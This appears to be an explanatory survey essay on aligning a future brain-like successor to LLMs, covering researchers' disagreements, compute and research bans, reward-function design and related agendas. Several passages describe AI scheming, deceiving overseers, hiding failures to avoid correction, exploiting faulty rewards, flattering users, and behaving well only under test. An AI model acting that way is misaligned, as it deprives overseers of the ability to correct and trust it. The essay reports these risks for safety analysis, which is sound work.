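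Waiting could also make things worse if it gave people time to replace LLMs. *How hard a problem is alignment* says that its author's estimate of the danger fell over the past half-decade mainly because of properties of LLMs. Anyone who became less worried for that reason would have to reconsider if something else replaced LLMs. One commenter on an optimistic essay about alignment had become more pessimistic over the previous year because he now expected AGI later, and therefore expected developers to move to designs that don't reason in readable English and keep learning after training. He thought these changes would weaken the influence of human text. Another commenter replied that some of these designs might be easier to look inside than LLMs.

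Byrnes expects takeoff to last two years at most, which also makes it more important when researchers prepare. If AGI grew out of LLMs, they could study its weaker predecessors for years. They would have little to study if it came from a method that stayed obscure until shortly before superintelligence, so Byrnes thinks they should start now with what neuroscience has already learned about the brain.

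Byrnes hasn't softened this view as LLMs have improved. In June 2026, he repeated in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* that anyone who thinks carefully about superintelligence has good reason to expect it to scheme and be ruthless unless there is an alignment breakthrough first.

### Where LeCun disagrees

LeCun shares Byrnes's doubt about LLMs, and his forecast that his own alternative will take at least a decade fits easily within Byrnes's range. Both expect the successor to LLMs to learn a model of the world and use it to plan. Yet Byrnes feels less safe than LeCun does, so neither a long timeline nor doubt about LLMs is enough to make someone feel safe.

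LeCun and Byrnes disagree about whether designers can give the successor to language models a safe objective. LeCun's 2022 plan is for an AI that chooses actions to meet built-in objectives, and he thinks designers can choose ones that keep it under control. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write such an objective. In a long reply to the plan, he argued that LeCun had left the alignment problem unsolved. He says LeCun has not responded and still claims to have a good alignment plan.

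LeCun doesn't need to get the objective right the first time if designers can watch it fail in a weak system, correct it and try again. Byrnes expects this process to stop working once the AI is capable enough to hide its failures or prevent anyone from correcting them.

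## Which current safety and governance work would still help?

Most safety researchers study LLMs, and much of their work depends on features that a successor might lack. Aligning LLMs would still help, because they could do serious harm long before anyone invents a successor. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* therefore went too far in concluding that aligning LLMs doesn't really help if they can't speed up alignment research and aren't the path to AGI.

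### Training, interpreting and testing

Developers train LLMs to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that LLMs get their decency mostly from human writing. If so, the same training would have little decency to bring out in a successor that didn't imitate people. In *The case against AI control research* (January 2025), Wentworth doubted that most current alignment methods would still work after even fairly minor changes in AI. Greenblatt is more hopeful, and he also expects developers to keep using imitation in the successors to LLMs.

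The lessons companies have learned about rewards seem the most likely part of this work to carry over. Companies now look for faulty tasks that reward a model for cheating, and a successor that learned mainly from rewards would have even more opportunity to exploit such faults. So the most useful lessons may come from the part of LLM training that Byrnes thinks contributes least to what LLMs can do. Benchmarks for lying or flattery could also remain useful, because they test what a system says and don't depend on how it works. They would be much less informative about an AI that behaved well only when it suspected a test.

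Interpretability researchers look inside a model for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, then change a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. Their findings about one LLM would mean little for an AI with a different design, but researchers would keep much of the method. Finding a pattern and testing what it does should work on any artificial network, and neuroscientists already do something similar with brains. Many safety plans also depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which would be useless if an LLM's successor didn't reason in words. The commenter who thought some new designs might be easier to look inside works on recurrent networks, and he admits he may be biased because hardly anyone else in the field does.

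AI companies and governments also test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might not understand something during the test but figure it out later. At the hundredfold speed he assumes, a week between tests would be like nearly two years of study. Testers could let the AI learn before testing it, but that would make it more dangerous.

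Byrnes also expects that revealing how the AI worked would let others build on it too quickly for anyone to test it carefully, but if the developers kept it secret, outsiders couldn't assess the risk. Even so, he wants researchers to work out how to test an AGI in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, while the new method still looks irrelevant. Today's tests would give them a starting point, since a test of whether an AI can design a weapon doesn't depend on the AI's learning algorithm.

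Other researchers study how to limit what an untrusted model can do. Wentworth objects that scheming by early, roughly human-level AI is only a small part of the danger. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that preventing such scheming reduces the risk so reliably that the work deserves roughly 20% of the field's effort.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

Some people hope to use AI about as capable as human researchers to work out how to align a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks this plan is close to hopeless for brain-like AGI, because an AI that hasn't been aligned yet won't care whether anyone solves the problem. At best it will care about impressing people, who have often been impressed by mistaken ideas about alignment, and at worst it will try to deceive them.

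He adds an objection that applies particularly to a new paradigm. He expects that by the time a brain-like AGI could contribute usefully to alignment, its developers would need only a little more experimenting to reach superintelligence. Alignment would still require difficult conceptual work and foreseeing problems that nobody had met.

Suppose superintelligence is 30 person-years of research away, the top of Byrnes's range, and alignment would take 1,000 (an invented figure). An AGI that did the work of 1,000 researchers could finish the superintelligence research in 11 days and the alignment research in a year. A faster AGI would shorten both by the same factor. The developers, and anyone else who had a copy or discovered the same method, would therefore have to use it for alignment research while refusing to use it for superintelligence research. If superintelligence also needed 1,000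 person-years, as it might if many ideas were still missing, the plan would look much better. So this objection depends heavily on Byrnes's prediction of a very short takeoff.

Byrnes doesn't object to using LLMs for help, though he expects them to remain tools. In 2025 he polled his followers on X, and most respondents said LLMs helped programmers more than integrated development environments (IDEs) did, though a substantial minority disagreed.

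An August 2026 experiment from Anthropic's Fellows Program, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is hard to reconcile with that view. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failings of LLMs, including deception, flattery, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety scores at once without greatly reducing the models' general ability.

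The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failings. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

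The comparison may favour the agents, because they could optimise against the benchmarks while the people had to produce a method in one attempt. But agents that choose their own approach and gain nothing from expert guidance are doing more than helping people write code. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a new paradigm. The agents had scores to aim at, and Byrnes and Ruthenis already expect LLMs to do well on tasks like that. Nobody can write a benchmark for the failings of an AI that doesn't exist, and the larger models in the experiment were also LLMs.

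*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on measurable problems might not extend to the rest of alignment research. Many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so people and AI agents could all miss the same mistakes. The AI's research could then look convincing but contain serious errors, and the developers would build the next AI in the false belief that they had aligned it. The paper sets aside cases where the AI sabotages the work, as well as cases where nobody finds a solution, since the developers would then at least know that they had failed.

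Demski described a small case of this in his 2025 dialogue with Benson-Tilsen. When he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, the proofs looked plausible but usually assumed what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made the same mistake in ways that were harder to spot. He blamed training that pushes models to give users what they ask for, even when they should admit they don't know how. LLMs have become far better at mathematics since then, partly because a computer can check a formal proof, but no existing program can check whether an argument about a future AI's motives is sound.

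Wentworth thinks this kind of wrong but convincing research is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate scheming. He also guesses that strong AI still needs about one more discovery as big as the transformer, so he is less willing to extrapolate from today's models.

If the sceptics are right that LLMs can't become superintelligent, LLMs have one advantage over brain-like AGI as research assistants, because they can help with alignment for years without putting anyone within days of superintelligence. They can write simulations, search the neuroscience literature and check mathematics, all of which would help someone study a successor that nobody has built yet. Byrnes's objection about timing therefore doesn't apply to them, and his objection about motives largely doesn't either, if he is right that today's models mostly aren't scheming.

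But people could use the same help to look for the successor to LLMs. One commenter on Wentworth's essay raised a similar objection to getting more useful research out of AI. Suppose that, without AI help, alignment would take 30 years and finding and building the successor would take 20. If LLMs doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 15 years and AGI would arrive first, after 10. If LLMs made alignment research three times faster and work on the successor only one and a half times faster, alignment would be finished first, after 10 years, and AGI would arrive after about 13.

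LLMs might speed up the search for their successor more than the work needed to make it safe, unless people deliberately direct more of the help towards safety. Byrnes expects LLMs to be poor at finding a new paradigm, but the people looking for one mostly run small, cheap experiments, which coding agents handle well. Coding agents are less useful for conceptual work on alignment. Nobody has measured which kind of research LLMs speed up more.

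Byrnes can imagine more advanced AI helping in two ways. One is a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI, such as breaking into every data centre in the world to secure or destroy the chips. The other is a very powerful AI with good motives that does what it thinks best instead of just following instructions. Both would require people to have already solved much of the alignment problem and to trust a single system with enormous power.

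### Where should one more researcher go?

The value of adding a person to one kind of safety work depends on which kind of AI becomes AGI. For each possibility, it is roughly:

chance of the possibility × share of the work that carries over to it × how much one more person matters there

The total value of safety work is the sum of its value under each possibility. In an invented example, 1,900 of 2,000 safety researchers study LLMs and 100 study a successor, which roughly fits Byrnes's impression that more than 95% of the field takes LLMs for granted. A tenth of the work on each would carry over to the other.

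If LLMs become AGI, the field will have had the equivalent of 1,910 useful researchers. If the successor does, the field will have had the equivalent of 290 (the 100 specialists plus a tenth of the other 1,900). Suppose each doubling of useful researchers adds the same value. One more useful researcher then adds nearly seven times as much value if the successor becomes AGI as if LLMs do (1/290 compared with 1/1,910).

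For someone who gives LLMs a 50% chance, an extra LLM researcher is worth:

0.5 × 1 × 1/1,910 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1/290 ≈ 0.0004

An extra researcher on the successor is worth:

0.5 × 0.1 × 1/1,910 + 0.5 × 1 × 1/290 ≈ 0.0018

That is about four times as much. The table shows how this ratio changes with the chance that LLMs become AGI and with the share of LLM work that carries over.

| Chance that LLMs become AGI | Value of an extra researcher on the successor, if 10% of LLM work carries over | The same, if 50% carries over |
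|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 times an LLM researcher's | 0.45 times |
| 50% | 4 times | about equal |
| 10% | 8.6 times | 1.8 times |

If only 10% of LLM safety work carries over to alternatives, someone would have to be at least 87% sure that LLMs will lead to AGI before an extra LLM researcher was the better choice. If half carries over, the threshold falls to about 50%. So two people who agree on the chances for LLMs can reasonably disagree about where the next researcher should go, and people fairly confident in LLMs can still think too few researchers work on alternatives.

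The example probably overstates the value of work on the successor. It assumes that the 100 specialists are studying the right successor, and that they get as much done as people who have a working system to experiment on. If they got only half as much done, the figures in the middle column would fall to 0.9, 2.2 and 4.4. A researcher who is good at experiments on LLMs might also be much less useful in neuroscience.

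The value of current work also depends on when AGI arrives, which is why Benson-Tilsen complains that the field puts too much into plans for AGI within ten years. Starting a research field or training a generation of students takes longer to produce results, but such projects lose little of their value if AGI probably isn't close. If the discovery needed for AGI has a 4% chance of happening each year, and development then takes three years, the chance that AGI arrives within five years is about 8%. A project that needs five years to produce results therefore loses only about 8% of its expected value.

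The usual reply is that each person's work makes more difference if AGI comes soon. One researcher, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that the danger is greater if AGI comes soon, and that planning is easier because the world will still be much like today's. The researcher added that work aimed at the near future usually turns out to be useful later, whereas long-term plans are less useful if AGI comes early.

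If the chance of AGI arriving soon is 50%, any extra leverage justifies prioritizing work aimed at the near future. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at under 4%. With the other 96% on later dates, an hour of work aimed at the near future has to matter at least 24 times as much as an hour aimed at later dates. It could, but someone would have to argue for such a large number. The claim that earlier AGI is more dangerous also assumes that time makes people safer. Byrnes expects a later AGI to use a more dangerous method, so he has much less reason to accept that claim.

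Safety researchers could also work on LLMs now and move to the successor once they can see what it is, but this plan depends on a slow takeoff. If all 2,000 switched as soon as the new method did something impressive, and takeoff lasted two years, they would put in 4,000 person-years, twice as much as 100 specialists would in 20 years. If takeoff lasted two weeks, they would put in about 77. Extra people also can't do much to speed up some research, because each idea depends on the last.

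### Would limits on computing catch it?

Many proposals for controlling AI depend on the large amount of computing needed to train it. Training a leading LLM takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, so governments could locate the chips and monitor their use. Byrnes thinks this would help only slightly with the next paradigm, because he expects that paradigm to need very little computing. He thinks that once people know how it works, tens of thousands of groups or individuals around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

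The most detailed proposal to test this against is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

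Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like AGI would take 2 × 10^22 operations, twice the level at which the draft requires approval. But a group with 16 unmonitored H100s could finish the run in two weeks if each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, and inspectors would have no particular reason to look at them. The table compares his estimate with higher ones.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft treaty |
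|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10^22 | 2 weeks | Needs approval, but easy to hide |
| 50 times higher | 10^24 | 2 years | Largest run allowed, and possible to hide |
| Greenblatt's inefficient early version (1,000 times higher) | 2 × 10^25 | 40 years | Banned, and impossible to hide on so few chips |

The best argument for limits on computing is in the last row. If Greenblatt is right that a very large cluster will produce the first powerful system of the new kind, the treaty would block that system. How long the delay lasted would depend on how fast the method became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall below the ban's threshold after 2.7 years and reach Byrnes's figure after 6.3. The delay could be longer, because developers couldn't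 run the large experiments that would have shown them what to improve.

Even a few years would be valuable if safety researchers used them well. But a limit on large computers also gives people a reason to look for methods that need only small ones. Researchers who could no longer train big LLMs might start working on those methods, which are what Byrnes fears most.

A limited pause by one country looks even weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They base these estimates on the current gaps between developers. If the next method needed only a few chips, a small group anywhere could find it first, and the current ranking of developers would be a poor guide to who was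 closest.

### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues' draft limits research as well as computing. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer, and it explicitly covers "other artificial intelligence paradigms" as well as machine learning. A technical body would decide which restricted projects countries had to monitor and which they had to ban. Countries couldn't fund, publish or teach the banned ones. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

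They give three reasons for going this far. First, steady improvements would make ever smaller clusters dangerous, until ordinary consumer computers were enough. Second, a single discovery could bring years of progress without warning. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Third, in an argument close to Byrnes's, other paradigms would probably need far less computing, so the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

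The draft is less clear about when the ban would apply to other paradigms. Article VIII covers them from the start, but an earlier summary of the plan says the restrictions may eventually expand to them if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. If takeoff is as sharp as Byrnes expects, an international committee would have at most two years, and perhaps only a few days, to approve a ban that depended on such evidence.

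Countries would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But they are counting people who can advance today's AI, and a new paradigm might come from a neuroscientist or a small university group that inspectors hadn't thought to interview.

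Inspectors would also check that training runs in the monitored range used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. These checks might catch a careless developer who asked for permission, but not one who used only 16 chips without asking.

Byrnes says the path to AGI runs through researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code online. An effective ban on this would therefore stop the work he considers most dangerous. But he thinks such a ban is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, whether or not it would be a good idea. Governments can keep nuclear secrets off the internet, but he finds it hard to imagine them treating papers about toy models the same way. He also recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, and he says the restrictions completely failed to stop it spreading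 and were struck down as unconstitutional.

Scher and colleagues have better precedents for inspecting factories and data centres than for policing research. They point out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing did not ban underground tests because they were hard to detect. Small AI experiments would be even harder to detect, but their draft agreement would restrict some of them anyway. The ban could still slow the search by cutting off funding, conferences and open publication, even if it missed people working in private. It might also hinder safety research that depends on understanding how the brain learns, since a good explanation could help somebody build the AI. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

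Any ban would need public support, and Byrnes worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people trying to replace them. He says almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous research already describes it in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and even "interpretability".

Warnings about superintelligence can be worded in a way that seems to exempt new methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty opens by warning that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods". The draft also covers other methods, and MIRI doesn't mean that those would be safe. But a company with a new method could quote that sentence and claim that the warning didn't apply to it.

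Campaigners could warn about AGI in general rather than LLMs, describing it as a dangerous technology that somebody will invent one day. Byrnes imagines them replying that people tried this for decades and almost nobody listened until LLMs gave the public something to look at, and he has no good answer. If he is right about LLMs, the message that gets attention is partly wrong, and campaigners who correct it may lose some of their audience.

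He does support some smaller measures. Governments could announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and changes to liability rules might help. He also favours teaching people about extinction risk without tying it to LLMs. He expects this teaching to delay AGI only slightly, but thinks it has other benefits, including more support for safety research.

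## What do they work on instead?

Byrnes works on the reward function of a brain-like AGI, the part that programmers would write themselves. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he imagined developers who have found the brain's learning method but don't know what reward function to give it. He wants a good answer to be published before then. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have funded this work since August 2022. Wentworth, Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen each chose a different problem.

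### The reward function

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes pointed out that a tiny change in code can reverse what an AI learns to do. AlphaZero becomes superhuman at winning Othello if programmers reward it for winning, but superhuman at losing if they swap a plus sign and a minus sign. Yet he guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who study how the brain learns from rewards but mostly ignore the circuits that produce them.

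Almost every reward function that researchers use depends only on what the AI does or what happens in the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviourist" in *Reward Function Design* (2025), and they can't distinguish an honest AI from a dishonest one that never gets caught. He is looking for a reward function that also depends on what the AI is thinking, and he believes people have one. He would refuse if an all-powerful being offered to buy his wife a bubble tea in exchange for letting it vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens, even if nobody would ever find out. The thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant to him in the same way as stubbing a toe. An AI with a behaviourist reward function would get the tea without being penalised for the aliens' deaths.

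### How the brain might produce sympathy

If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes believes, genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity in a person's cortex will mean "my friend is in pain". But the person's innate drives somehow respond to that pattern. Byrnes proposed an explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

1. Innate circuits in Priya's brainstem respond to Tom's face and voice. They switch on a signal, somewhere in her hypothalamus or brainstem, that means roughly "I'm thinking of a person".
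2. A learning circuit, perhaps in the amygdala (a small region involved in emotion), learns which patterns in her cortex usually accompany that signal. From then on, a memory of Tom can switch the signal on too.
3. This circuit learns only when a real person is present. Otherwise it would learn that memories of Tom come without a face or a voice, and Priya would stop reacting to absent friends.
4. The signal makes her cortex ignore sensations from her own body for a fraction of a second. If her cortex represents pain at that moment, the pain is probably Tom's. Her hypothalamus and brainstem can recognise it with the help of a second learning circuit, which has learned from her own injuries what pain looks like in her cortex and signals to them when it appears.
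5. Another circuit turns Tom's apparent feeling into a reward or a punishment for Priya.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes added that the result depends on whether Priya regards Tom as a friend or an enemy and on how important he seems to her. A simplified formula would be:

reward = (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × importance × how good Tom seems to feel

If Tom's pain counts as −3 and his importance as 2, Priya gets a reward of −6 if he is a friend and +6 if he is an enemy. Byrnes calls the effect for friends Sympathy Reward. If Tom is thinking about Priya at the time, perhaps because he has just looked her in the eye, the same circuit rewards her for pleasing him. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward, and thinks it leads people to follow norms, seek status and take pride in themselves.

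The innate detector for other people has the best support, because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else when they mate, fight or raise young. But Byrnes can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "thinking of a person" signal is. He names likely brain areas for the learning circuit, but doesn't know how the brain switches its learning on and off. He is fairly confident about the brief loss of attention to one's own body, and describes the final circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. These ratings are his own and assume that the cortex learns from scratch, which many researchers dispute.

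Experimenters could trace where the brain's face detector sends its output and study each target. Byrnes says his armchair hypotheses need this kind of data, especially from connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Behavioural studies are less useful here. USC Dornsife reported an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards, and kept caring after the rewards stopped. This suggests that people can learn sympathy, but many rival theories would also predict that.

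A reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's 2025 essay on approval, asked why people punish harmless offences such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Wanting approval could keep the habit going but couldn't start it. Byrnes replied that something non-social probably starts the pattern. If so, his circuit explains less by itself than it first seemed to. The latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a preprint.

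### Could an AI have drives like these?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers what reward function he would tell a team to write if it already had a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI, its rivals were at most a year or two behind, and it was too late for a treaty. This is the worst case he considers likely.

He thinks Sympathy Reward alone would be a disaster, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward could counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. He would probably leave the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering out of the AI by fixing its friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". But he worries that an AI lacking a major human emotion might misread people who have it.

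To build the drives, developers would have the AI watch many videos until it formed its own concepts of human emotions, then find and label those concepts inside it. Ordinary face and speech recognition software would do the job of the human brainstem. People would also talk to the AI and praise its work, and the developers would choose whose praise it cared about.

Controlling which virtues the AI becomes proud of is harder. In Byrnes's example, Bob might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire people who know about it. An AI that cared mainly about praise from a man named Hugh would probably learn to seem honest, since Hugh praises it whenever it seems honest. Byrnes would rather start from a desire, giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion and hoping that this grows into pride in telling people the truth. He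 explains his own scrupulous honesty the same way.

Byrnes's favourite plan is to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything, work out what people could do about superintelligence and talk to them about the options. Byrnes usually criticises relying on AI for alignment research, but in this plan he expects people to have mostly solved alignment first and the AI to work mainly on strategy. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but he prefers it because the others look worse.

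It might fail because human decency may depend on the chance of getting caught, which would disappear for an AI much more powerful than everyone else. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote that his biggest worry about this approach was that human social instincts may work well only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power. But people sometimes care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can manipulate a cartoon character into liking them. By July he had concluded that this kind of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if developers set it up correctly.

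The AI would also need the right balance between sympathy and pride. Byrnes argues that extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some level in between should work. But he admits that as developers turned sympathy up, the AI might switch abruptly from ignoring people's happiness to forcing it on them, with no useful setting in between.

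Another problem is when to stop teaching the AI what is good. If developers keep updating its reactions from labelled examples, it will eventually find situations where the labels are wrong and exploit them. If they stop, the AI will keep learning about the world until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes leans towards accepting gradual change in the AI's values, since human societies already live with changing values.

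After years of work he has a theory of where kindness might come from, but no reward function that anyone could test. He plans to study personality next. People with similar innate drives turn out very differently, and he wants to know which differences in the strength of those drives make someone care about the truth instead of telling others what they want to hear.

### Wentworth's search for shared concepts

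Developers who want an AI to care about human wellbeing may first have to find that concept inside it. Wentworth hopes to prove his hypothesis about shared concepts. With a proof, developers would know what to look for.

His central idea is the "natural latent". Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden quantity that explains them. The quantity is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

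- Once someone knows the quantity, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Someone can work out the quantity from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

For example, let X₁ be 10,000 flips of a bent coin and X₂ another 10,000. The coin's bias explains everything the two sets have in common, and either set is enough to estimate that bias to within about half a percentage point.

Suppose two AIs make the same predictions about the flips but explain them with different natural latents, A and B. Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to calculate B. Given A, the two sets of flips are independent, so the two calculations of B are independent too. But they always give the same answer, and independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. So A determines B, and by the same argument B determines A, which means the AIs have the same concept under different names.

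Real observations, like the coin, meet these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have extended the proof to approximate cases. A more serious weakness is that the proof applies only to concepts that meet the conditions. Temperature meets them, since any part of a cup of tea is enough to measure it, but nobody has shown that "what is good for people" does.

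Engineers would also need a way to make the AI want whatever they had found. Wentworth has suggested that if an AI has a general ability to search for plans, engineers could point that search at the right concept. Byrnes has a similar plan for planting desires directly in a brain-like AGI, but he dislikes that it seems to fit badly with an AI that keeps learning. Ruthenis's research also depends on shared concepts. He hopes to produce a model of the world that people can read, without building an agent that acts on it.

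### The mathematics of ideal agents

Wyeth's field starts from AIXI, an ideal reward-seeking agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so a program 100 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one 110 bits long. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Mathematicians can prove what such an agent would do without knowing how a real one will work, which makes the theory attractive to researchers who expect a new paradigm.

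AIXI treats the world as separate from itself. None of its programs describes a world that contains AIXI, so it can't understand that smashing its computer would end its existence. A real AGI would run on a computer it could reach. In 2025, Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, extended the theory to agents that want things other than reward, and had to decide how such an agent should value a future in which its observations stop. This is useful groundwork but far from instructions for building a safe machine, and Wyeth has turned to research that could be useful sooner.

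Vanessa Kosoy, another mathematician, works on a theory of how an AI could learn what a person wants and pursue it. Byrnes considered asking a brain-like AGI to finish her programme, but decided against it because nobody has a list of well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would lead to an aligned superintelligence. He thinks drawing up that list takes judgement about the whole strategic situation, so the AGI would end up doing much the same job as his truth-seeking nerd.

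### Benson-Tilsen and smarter researchers

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment may be too hard for the people now working on it, so he wants to make it possible for more brilliant people to be born. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes technology that lets parents choose or alter their children's genes.

The simplest method is already in use. Parents who conceive by IVF can test their embryos and implant the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. Suppose the score explains 10% of the variation in IQ across the population. Siblings differ in it about half as much, so its standard deviation among a couple's embryos is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle:

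1.54 × 3.4 ≈ 5 points

If every child in a group gained 5 IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would nearly triple, but from only about one in 700. Genetic scores also usually predict less well within families than across a population. Benson-Tilsen is therefore more interested in stronger methods that are still experimental, such as making many changes to the DNA of a cell that develops into an egg or sperm.

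His plan takes a long time because children have to grow up. Suppose the first of them begin research 30 years from now. The table uses the same simple model as before, with three years to develop an AGI after the discovery.

| Yearly chance of discovering the new method | Chance that AGI has not arrived after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 58% |
| 4% | 33% |
| 8% | 11% |

Anna, the invented believer in LLMs, gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2060, so she would expect the plan to be too late. For someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's doubts, a one-in-three or better chance that the plan arrives in time could be very valuable, especially if a ban delayed AGI further. Raising the intelligence of adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to raise it much. Unlike the other programmes, the plan also raises ethical questions about inequality and what parents may choose for their children.

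### Making an AI cautious instead of kind

A reader of Byrnes's essays put forward a rival to human-like drives, based on work by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Developers would train an AI to be extremely averse to risk, so that a small, certain payment would appeal to it more than a gamble on taking over the world. If w is what the AI ends up with, its satisfaction would be:

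1 − e^(−αw)

The AI's satisfaction never exceeds 1, however much it gains. Suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability q and leave the AI with nothing if it failed. The AI prefers to cooperate if its payment is more than −ln(1 − q) ÷ α. With α at 0.01 per dollar, about $2 is enough when a rebellion has a 2% chance of success, and $69 when it has a 50% chance. The reader argued that this would work for almost any AI that learns from rewards, whatever its other goals, so it should still work if the paradigm changes.

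Byrnes replied that the caution that keeps an AI from risking rebellion would also encourage flattery. Suppose a company asks the AI how to stop a rival from releasing a dangerous superintelligence. Advice that merely sounds good is sure to earn the AI $500, while honest advice may earn nothing because people might reject it. A cautious AI would therefore give the advice that sounds good.

The reader suggested paying the AI later, once the results were known. Byrnes pointed out that if the AI's advice failed, everyone would be dead and nobody could withhold the money. His objection is strongest for advice that people can't check in time. For tasks they can check, the scheme would have an advantage over relying on kindness, because developers wouldn't have to understand the AI's other aims.

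### Is it too early?

A common objection to this work is that nobody can align a system that nobody has designed. Byrnes answers that he knows one important fact about brain-like AGI, that it will have a reward function. His answer works only if AGI turns out to be brain-like. Wentworth and Wyeth don't assume a particular type of AI, but their results are so general that developers would struggle to use them.

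One reader suggested having computers search by trial and error for reward functions that make simulated AIs cooperate. Byrnes agreed that developers will need experiments to tune the details, since human drives cause trouble when they are too strong or too weak. But he thinks they first need a theory to find a family of reward functions that contains some good ones. Simulations could also mislead them, because an AI that learned compassion among other AIs might be indifferent to people.

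*My research agenda and work* describes a compromise, which is to try to predict how developers will extend LLMs, for example by adding continual learning, and to plan for the new alignment problems that would follow. This gives the research a more definite target, because LLMs already exist. The paper considers an extended LLM the most likely route to AI that could take over, but grants that something like Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

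### Could the work help someone build the dangerous system?

Explaining how the brain learns might bring AGI closer. Byrnes told Shapira that his policy is to keep some of his ideas about the missing learning method to himself. In practice, he writes at length about the brain's rewards and much less about the cortex.

Rewards are a safer subject because a reward function is useless without something that can learn from it. Byrnes also expects developers to make money from early brain-like systems without his help, as long as the systems are weak enough to control, but a promising alignment plan could encourage them to go ahead. He asks readers not to start a brain-like AGI project in the hope of doing it safely. He thinks OpenAI, the chip company Groq and Astera itself got into AGI that way, and he says the extra competition has only made things worse.

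Byrnes is one of a few people at Astera who work on safety. His position is awkward because he can withhold his own ideas but not those of his colleagues who are trying to build brain-like AGI. He writes that these colleagues don't all share his view of the extinction risk, and that Astera, like most groups with similar aims, is strongly committed to publishing its ideas and code promptly.

The mathematical work carries some of the same risk. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on universal intelligence under Hutter before co-founding DeepMind. Benson-Tilsen can't control what the brilliant children his work is meant to produce will choose to do, and some of them might prefer to build AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes wrote that almost everyone in the field thinks many of the others are making things worse, and that they probably think the same of him.

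### How would they know if they were right?

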